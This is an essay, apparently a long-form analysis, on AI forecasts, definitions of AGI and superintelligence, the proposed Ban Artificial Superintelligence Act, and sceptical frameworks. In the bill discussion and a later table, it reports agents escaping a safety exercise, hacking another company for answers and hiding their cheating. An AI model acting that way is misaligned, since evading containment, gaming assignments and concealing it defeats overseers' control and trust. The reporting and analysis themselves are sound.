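| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the old model |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
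| November 2026 | All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

A forecast date that only ever moves later is a typical sign of a degenerating programme. These dates moved later by years and then began to move earlier again with the change announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so the forecasters were responding to evidence. But Lakatos also required a programme to predict surprising facts, not only respond to them afterwards.

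The December 2025 revision moved the date and also implied that AI would speed up research less in the years before full automation. People could check that prediction within a year, so the revision was theoretically progressive. If METR is right, the prediction was wrong, and the original story was more accurate on this point.

The August revision mainly improved the measurement. Nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would, so the revision gave most weight to a new quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. This factor minus one is assumed to grow exponentially, since a factor of one means no help. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a factor of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and full automation at a factor of 20. The factor minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2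 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027.

This forecast depends much less on the kind of curve that titotal criticised, but it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. Kokotajlo was struck that the new method, the old one and a third based on revenue had all "independently" given about the same date. But he had guessed the settings for all three, and the authors concede in the update that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Three months later they abandoned the date the methods had agreed on.

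In November they kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining futures fit the measured speed-up because the authors selected them for it, so the fit is not evidence for the model. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. As an account of 2026, the revision accommodates a surprise without explaining it.

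However, it does make new predictions about 2027, some of which can be checked soon. Half of the selected futures contain a superhuman AI researcher by February. A simpler method, which extends the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, gives July or September, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. If February passes without such a system, the odds of the selected futures will halve relative to the view that none will arrive before 2028.

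Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and that mastering other fields may require data that a research laboratory can't produce quickly. That seems right, so the forecast still depends partly on the takeoff model's assumptions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

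It may be hard to tell whether that milestone has arrived. The authors define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company will test this directly, so outsiders will have to depend on surveys like OpenAI's and on evidence that companies may redact. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Its authors are calling for a pause, and if they get one, their model can be judged only by the pace of progress before it.

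## Defining AGI and superintelligence in forecasts and in law

Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman AI researcher they expect, even if it will be hard to recognise. In 2026, the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so at the end of 2027, supporters and critics could look at the same machine and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

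The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For LEAP's eighth survey, in 2026, the institute defined AGI by the share of tasks an AI must be able to do, the level of expert it must match and how much it may cost.

Such details can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI means AI that does 95% of computer-based tasks as well as an experienced professional, for no more than the professional's pay. A system that does 97% of the tasks at three times that cost isn't AGI. If chips then become cheap enough, the same system becomes AGI with no change in its abilities. That result is sensible for someone worried about their job, but for someone worried about machines escaping human control, when the system could first do the tasks matters more than when it became cheap.

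### Most professions, or most workers?

Good definitions are hard to write, even with care. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because people associated them with particular groups and opinions. Instead they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was.

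Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most professions" in their survey. Suppose a country has 1,000 professions and a machine can do 600 of them, all office jobs. If those jobs employ only 40% of workers, because so many people cook, clean, drive or nurse, the machine meets the definition only if we count professions rather than workers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a machine that meets the definition by 2040, but nobody knows whether each respondent was counting professions or workers.

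An earlier survey asked people at a 2009 conference on AGI about narrower milestones. They gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. A question about "human-level AI" could have meant any of these, so the answers could have differed by up to fifteen years.

A vague definition of AGI can cost money when it is part of a contract. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft fewer rights to technology that counted as AGI than to OpenAI's other technology. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied the term to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies announced that a panel of independent experts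 would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

Applying the profit test is mostly a matter of accounting, but a company might earn $100 billion from a system that places advertisements very well and can do little else. A panel can examine what the system does, though the verdict will depend on who the panel's members are.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

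It isn't clear why each ability should count for a tenth of the score. Three of the ten are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 got only 8 of the 30 points for them. If we treat memory as a single ability and weight the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 65%.

Adding up the points also lets a strength make up for a missing ability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system with that same zero and full marks for everything else would score 90%, even though it could work with someone for a year without learning their name. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this problem. Later in 2025, Fares Fourati proposed an average that penalises uneven abilities, which puts GPT-5 at about 24%. That figure and the original total come from the same ten scores, so the claim that GPT-5 is "more than halfway to AGI" depends partly on the choice of average.

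The list of abilities is open to question because psychologists derived it from which test scores correlate in people. Adults who do well in mathematics can nearly always remember what happened yesterday, so nobody needs to check. The tests may miss other abilities that people take for granted in one another and machines lack.

Still, the method has an advantage over an undefined "AGI" because a critic can recalculate the total with different weights. The separate scores are more useful than the total, since developers can use them to decide what to work on and employers can use them to decide what to watch for.

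### Do shifting definitions mean the idea is failing?

Some critics argue that the definition of AGI keeps changing because AGI is a degenerating research programme, in Lakatos's sense of one whose revisions only accommodate failures. In their account, AGI once meant human-level ability in all areas, and the Turing test was the standard. When language models could hold convincing conversations but still reasoned badly, researchers decided that the test had never been good enough. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on performance. The critics accept that revision because it implied that measured abilities would keep improving, which happened.

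The critics are harsher about how supporters of AGI responded when AI systems scored well on one benchmark after another but brought little benefit to many companies that tried to use them. Supporters then wrote harder benchmarks or defined AGI by economic value. In 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that existing systems already have human-level general intelligence, using a definition that doesn't require a body or autonomy. The critics conclude that supporters have lowered the standard until current machines meet it, and no longer predict anything.

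The dates don't fit this story well. OpenAI published its economic definition in 2018, before any language model could hold a convincing conversation. Müller and Bostrom defined their milestone by the ability to do human professions in 2012, and they didn't require any particular inner process either. The definitions also haven't all become easier to meet. GPT-5 would pass many informal versions of the Turing test, but it fell far short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard.

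The critics also relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which leading models scored a few per cent in early 2025. They took the low scores as a sign that the models couldn't handle new problems. Less than a year later, a Google model scored 84.6%.

A more basic problem is that Lakatos was judging series of theories, and a definition such as "AGI means doing most professions" predicts nothing until it is used in a forecast such as "AGI will arrive by 2030." The charge is fair when someone makes a dated forecast, sees it fail, and then rescues it with an easier definition. It doesn't apply to researchers who choose a new definition for a new question, and disagreement among researchers doesn't justify applying it to the whole field.

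In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for improving a rough concept, and he gave four criteria for doing it well. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should have exact rules, and it should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws. It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

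His example was the word "fish", which people once used for whales as well. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that left whales out, because they could say many more true things about the animals that remained. The word already had a meaning before the change, and the zoologists were justified in narrowing it.

On these criteria, the $100 billion test is exact and simple but bears little resemblance to what people mean by general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues' score is closer to that meaning and fairly exact. It is not yet clear whether the score is fruitful, but it would be if, for example, a model's scores on the ten abilities predicted which jobs it could do.

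The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one can change the subject. This is a risk with forecasts. If somebody predicted in 2013 that machines would do the work of most professions by 2040, a high score on a test from 2025 doesn't show that they were right. People can avoid the problem by using new definitions for new forecasts and grading old ones by their original wording.

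### What the superintelligence bill would ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so whether an engineer has committed a crime could depend on the definition of superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in the current Congress, but several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

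One bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published by Sanders and Casar on 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A machine exactly as good as people at everything, which most writers would call an AGI, would therefore be a superintelligence under the summary but not under this part of the bill.

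Both versions set a much lower standard than Bostrom, who requires an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. President Trump uses the word even more loosely. In the week of the bill's release, he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump wants to win the race for "superintelligence" and Senator Sanders wants to ban it, but they may be using the word for different machines.

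The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, and a system could meet it without being generally intelligent, for example by being extremely good at designing viruses. But nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so inspectors would have to infer it from indirect evidence.

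The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" serve that purpose. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

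Reason reads the bill as forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. It argues that the bill would therefore outlaw AI already in use, citing the sponsors' statement in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

### Trying the clauses on real systems

Whether a current chatbot beats human performance in most domains or tasks depends on which people it is compared with and how tasks are counted. It would get better marks than a typical adult in written exams on most school and university subjects, but it would win much less often against a specialist in each subject who had a week to do a piece of work. If each multiplication counts as a separate task, a pocket calculator beats people at trillions of tasks, although nobody wants to ban calculators. Without a list of tasks and a group of people for comparison,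 two honest inspectors could disagree about the same chatbot.

The clause on AI research is easier to apply to Anthropic's models, because METR has estimated that AI has made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Reason accepts that people could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but says that "automate" has no such qualifier. However, "automate" could mean taking over all of the research process or only part of it, and Claude has automated much of the coding while people still choose research directions. The sponsors' press release suggests that they mean part of it, and on that reading Reason is right that the clause covers existing models.

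An outsider would also struggle to check how much a model speeds up AI research. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company, and its estimate still covers a wide range. The speedup depends on the user as well as the model, since a model that helps a laboratory with thousands of chips won't speed up AI research at a business that does none. A better clause would state a speedup factor and a baseline, as Anthropic's own policy does with its threshold of two.

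The clause on deceiving humans covers even more, if the full wording is as broad as Roll Call's description. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked another company to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The clause is meant to catch this behaviour. But Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, also deceives humans when it bluffs. A court might exempt it by reasoning that bluffing at poker could not lead to superintelligence. The court would then have to decide which kinds of deception could, and computer scientists disagree about that.

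The bill's temporary pause on "advanced" AI is much easier to apply. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values in its network) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

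6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

So it counts as advanced. It would not under an older Senate bill, S. 2938, which sets the threshold at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket. Anyone with the training records can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

The threshold is weak because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could match Llama's performance two years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the pause. The pause would still cover the original Llama model, although it is far weaker than today's best.

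### The case for broad wording

The sponsors argue more for the ban than for its wording, but their argument also supports broad terms. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Sanders says the companies' own leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology and are losing control of it. Casar complains that the technology is less regulated than "the average food truck". The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if safety fell behind, and says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back them up.

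If that is right, a narrow definition is dangerous. A company could design a system that falls just outside it, or find out only after a system has escaped that it meets the definition. Nobody knows which ability will matter most, so a law that applies only once superintelligence is proven may come too late. From this point of view, covering existing systems is not a flaw in the bill, because the sponsors think some of those systems are already too dangerous.

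This is a good argument for inspecting systems with worrying traits, but a weaker one for imprisoning the people who build them. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, and an engineer can't know whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence when experts disagree. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids.

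The broad wording also conflicts with the sponsors' other aims. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. But a system that can design medicines well may also be able to help design a chemical weapon. The bill's pause on advanced AI, which is meant to make it safe, ends once a new federal department has staff and rules. On Reason's reading, the ban on precursor traits has no end date, so a leading model could remain illegal after the pause ends.

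Stan notes that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The whole list would work better as a set of warning signs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a similar middle position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports a new AI agency and says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban.

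Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. That bill would also need to define the term. Reason says that the September bill uses the phrase once and never defines it, and that every leading AI company is already doing it in the broad sense.

### Which definitions could a stranger apply?

Here, a stranger means someone who did not help write the definition and has no stake in the answer, such as a judge or the referee of a bet.

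| Definition | Could a stranger apply it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | No | Whatever one would need to grade the forecast |
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | Only after deciding whether to count professions or workers | Cost, and work at the highest level |
| Share of tasks, level of expert and cost (LEAP) | Yes, with an agreed list of tasks and people to mark them | Abilities that aren't on the list |
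| Ten abilities, 10 points each | Yes | Physical work, and usefulness in a real job |
| About $100 billion in profits | Roughly | Everything except money |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks | No, without a list of tasks and a group of people | How far it beats them |
| "Greatly" accelerates AI research | No, without a number and the company's records | Dangers unrelated to research |
| 10²⁵ training operations | Yes, with the training records | What the system can do |

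For a forecast, the task-based definition is the best of these, because it is close to what most people want to know and a referee could apply it. The training threshold is a good way to decide which companies must allow inspections, though it is a poor definition of danger. Inspectors could then look for deception, hacking and faster research. Some vagueness in those terms does less harm at that stage, because inspectors can ask questions before anyone is charged with a crime.

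## Sceptical frameworks under the same tests

Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence because they expect companies to build it. Others reject the whole idea of superintelligence. Some find the concept confused, which is an objection to the word, and some expect progress to be too slow, which is a claim about the world. Sceptics often make both objections in the same paragraph.

### Chollet and the word "intelligence"

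In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, an animal's intelligence is specialised for its own way of life, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week.

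Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He illustrated this with three ways of predicting coin flips. The first always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. The second, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a chance of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* flips. After 150 heads and 75 tails that is 151/227, or about 67%, and the rule adapts to a coin with any bias. The third is a person looking for patterns. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at about one third, while the person notices the pattern and predicts every later flip. Each method is more general than the one before, although none beats chance on all sequences.

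This answers the argument from the theorem, and the rest of Chollet's claim is about word choice. People have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. Yudkowsky says that people can call this difference something other than a gap in intelligence, but the worry about a similar gap between machines and people remains.

### Chollet's claims about the world

Chollet also argued that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. A gifted child 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world today. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all share nearly the same design, so differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. No person could have worked out Go strategy alone and beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did it in three days. This is a good reply about Go, but it is weaker for subjects such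 as medicine, where an AI can't learn by playing millions of games against itself.

Chollet's riskiest claim was that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times faster. If METR is right that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, extra mental work speeds up AI design, and Chollet was wrong on this point. He could still be right that some other bottleneck will prevent runaway progress.

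His last argument was that science already improves itself, since better tools help scientists make better tools, yet its progress is only linear. He thought physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, though researchers needed ever longer training. But he had no unit for achievement in physics, so his claim of linear progress is as hard to check as Kurzweil's claim that "order" doubles. He also said that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor. Yudkowsky pointed to world output, which is a decisive counterexample.

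However, Yudkowsky mostly agreed with him about recent science. He blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to affect a single AI. Lakatos would have asked what new fact this explanation predicts, for instance that fields with less bureaucracy advance faster. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't include such a prediction.

By 2019, Chollet was defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, according to Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. That definition can be tied to a test, which "intelligence is situational" cannot. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, goes further and calculates a limit on what intelligence can do. In his model, a researcher picks a productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive. The chance that the next test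 succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × *r*

If 1% of the hypotheses are productive, the chances are 0.901 for a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 and 0.109 for a scientist with a β of 0.1, so the superintelligence advances 8.3 times as fast. If half are productive, it advances only 1.7 times as fast. The ratio never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9, however hard the problem is.

The claim is clear, but the limit depends on what the model assumes about human scientists. Luuk also tries a β of 0.009 for the scientist, which gives a limit of 100. The model also assumes that every test takes the same time whoever chooses it. That assumption suits drug trials better than software, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay. AI research is largely digital, so his argument applies less to an intelligence explosion than to what a superintelligence could do in a laboratory afterwards.

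### AI as normal technology

The most influential alternative to talk of superintelligence is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term allows for large effects. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because there are limits on how fast people can invent methods, turn them into products and adopt them. They also expect people to stay in control of AI without any technical breakthrough.

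The word "normal" adds almost nothing to this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but would not have conveyed the contrast with superintelligence. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that a machine able to do most human work would be highly abnormal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Both are fair objections to the title, but neither addresses the forecast of decades.

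Their guide calls the core of the thesis "almost tautological", because the core is mainly the claim that AI has its effects when people deploy it. Hardly anyone would deny that. The claims about decades and about control are not tautologies, and a reader can accept the core without accepting them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and in their guide they call it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they prefer to split intelligence into capability and power. This distinction is useful because a chess program can beat every human player and still have no power outside the game.

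But "incoherent" goes too far. They argue that human ability includes the use of tools, so better AI often improves both sides of a comparison between people and machines. But if people may always use the best AI, they can copy its answers, so it is true by definition that no AI could do much better than they do. Bostrom's definition makes sense if we compare the machine with people who don't have its help, and that comparison matters to anyone worried about what AI will do when nobody is supervising it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes this treatment of superintelligence and five other theses, including slow adoption.

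"AI as Normal Technology" makes two concrete predictions about ability that would count against its view if they failed. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction allows the human forecasters "simple automated tools", so a referee would have to decide in advance which tools count as simple. The second is hard to score. If an AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers do, for example, the donors might not think that giving was against their interests.

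Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts slow effects even if abilities advance rapidly, so new AI models are not evidence for or against it. When people disappointed by GPT-5 came round to the view, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. In the terms used earlier, the two give news about abilities a likelihood ratio of 1. The evidence has to come from adoption, and so far it is mixed. AI has had no large effect on output or employment, but most forecasters expected that too. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, so customers have been adopting AI quickly.

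The framework's position on recursive self-improvement has changed. The guide says that the framework holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because the most important limits lie outside the machine. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The later version therefore makes an exception for the case that people most want to know about. By Lakatos's standard, this part of the revision is degenerating, because it protects the framework by narrowing its claims.

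But Narayanan has also made a prediction that could prove wrong. Responding to a chart from Anthropic, he expects no sudden change even if AI automates 100% of the tasks in most office jobs. He thinks machines will do anything that can be specified as a task, and people will do the hard-to-specify work in between. The evidence so far is from programming, where many teams let AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers. Narayanan also warns that a closed loop with no people in it could end human control, and suggests regulating that loop instead of "superintelligence". This puts Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, close to Representative Casar's "skinny bill" on this point.

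### Naam and the strength of the loop

Naam (2026) accepts in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a better sceptical claim than most because others can recalculate the figure.

Smith (2026) summarises Naam's case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argues that each gain in ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, that faster progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration.

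Naam's chart of the loop uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute, a new group of economists, according to Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*. Their own figures are 9% per index point when 15% is needed, so the loop falls short by a factor of only about 1.7. Naam presumably gets a larger gap because OpenAI's records of real work show less help from AI than engineers report. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on the same work, calls this the most uncertain link in the model and says that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

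The argument about diminishing returns depends on the choice of axes. Suppose 10 points on an index cost $1 billion, 20 points cost $10 billion and 30 cost $100 billion. If we plot points against dollars, the curve soon looks almost flat, but if each step along the cost axis is a tenfold increase, the same figures lie on a straight line. Neither chart shows whether returns are diminishing, because that depends on what a point is worth. If every 10 points let AI do ten times as much research, the research bought by each dollar stays the same, but if they only double it, each dollar soon buys very little. On either chart, the next 10 points would bring the cost to $1 trillion on the same trend, unless better software made them cheaper.

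Naam's remaining argument was that progress hadn't accelerated. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Naam couldn't have seen the unreleased models' scores, but anyone repeating his case now has to drop that part or dispute METR's estimate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a stronger position, in Smith's summary. They accept that progress has sped up, but argue that each unit of it still takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Computing power was growing while the pace doubled, so the doubling doesn't refute their argument or Naam's claim about the strength of the loop.

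Naam has long been sceptical. In an earlier essay, he used protein folding to argue that some problems are too complex for a quick singularity. The pseudonymous writer Gwern cites AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Solving a problem perfectly in every case may be hopeless even when a good approximation is achievable. Naam says forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

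### A list of things not yet observed

El Louadi (2025) took a simpler approach in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He wrote that, sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in a machine, or lethal misalignment that nobody could fix. The paper is dated 30 November 2025, so this list is now a year old.

| Not observed by November 2025 | A year later |
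|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement without people | Still not observed, though AI now speeds up research at Anthropic |
| A break in the trend of progress | Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| A model that devises and deploys a new type of architecture | Hard to check, because companies rarely publish who had which idea |
| Autonomous strategic awareness | Undefined, but OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating |
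| Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix | Not observed |

The first row depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic's use of Claude qualifies in the broad sense, but El Louadi meant open-ended improvement by the machine alone, and in that sense he is still right.

AI 2027, one of El Louadi's two targets, did not expect even a superhuman coder before March 2027. AI 2027 and El Louadi would both have predicted no intelligence explosion by November 2025, so its absence was no reason to prefer either view. The absence of lethal misalignment in a superintelligence was no reason either, since that can't occur before a superintelligence exists.

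El Louadi's two charts are weaker than his list. The first shows progress as a smooth line, but he explains that he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a scaling law that turns computing power into performance. A line calculated from a smooth formula would have been smooth however the models actually performed.

The second shows annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains in points must eventually shrink. For example, a gain of 16.1 points from an invented starting score of 44% removes 29% of the remaining errors, and a gain of 3.6 points from an invented score of 88% removes 30%. El Louadi's figures are therefore compatible with steady progress.

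### Parrots and walls

Sceptics have their own jargon. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Each phrase can be restated as several different claims, some of which have held up better than others.

"Stochastic parrot" may mean that a model learns statistical patterns in text and uses them to produce more text. This describes the method but not its limits. The phrase may also mean that the model has no real understanding, which nobody can check without a test of understanding. The version that made a prediction was about unfamiliar problems. Carnegie Endowment (2023) said that AI systems built on statistical relationships couldn't cope with unfamiliar events and fabricated basic facts.

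The complaint about fabricated facts has held up better than the one about unfamiliar problems. In September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions that carry a million-dollar prize. It took 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in a passage that Smith quotes. By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The models couldn't have copied those solutions, because nobody had written them. People can still call the systems parrots, but we can no longer use that label to predict which problems they will fail to solve.

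The claim of "hitting a wall" can't be tested without a measure and a date. If it meant that scores on hard tests would stop rising, it was wrong. A defender might say that it referred only to gains from training larger models on more text, and that newer methods have hidden the slowdown. Todd names four sources of progress, including this one, and finds that all four have kept working. Marcus made a clearer forecast in 2025, which could be tested. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The advances have since happened, so Marcus was wrong.

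A sceptical phrase can express a testable claim. Lambert (2026) uses the title phrase of *Lossy self-improvement* to argue that AI does help to build better AI, as companies can already show, but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff, which they can't show. A fast takeoff would refute the claim.

### Who underestimated what

Sceptics often say that AI forecasts are hype. Todd checked this in October 2026 by comparing 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups, including his own. Some of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025. The forecast about unsolved mathematics came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024.

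| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
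| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem of the Millennium Prize kind | Median AI researcher: about 2054; Todd: a 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd says only a little, since what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Eighteen months is three times as long as promised, so "a little" understates the error at that end of the range. Todd's own two clear misses both predicted progress that was too slow, but his revenue forecast may turn out too high.

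One of his mistakes was not fully appreciating that, on a steady trend, a score's rise from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects the score to go from 10% to only 12% later will keep being surprised.

The choice of questions probably makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Half of the rows concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answer and companies have trained their models hardest, so these three rows partly repeat the same surprise. A forecast of 32% can also be too low by as much as 68 points, but too high by only 32. The forecasters were right about output and employment, where most people expected little change. Questions about wages, hospitals and household robots might have made the superforecasters look much better.

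Todd is not a neutral judge either, since critics had accused him of believing company hype in his March 2025 article. But he reports his 7% along with his successes, and the errors in the table are too large and too consistent to be explained by his selection alone. These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tasks that computers can mark.

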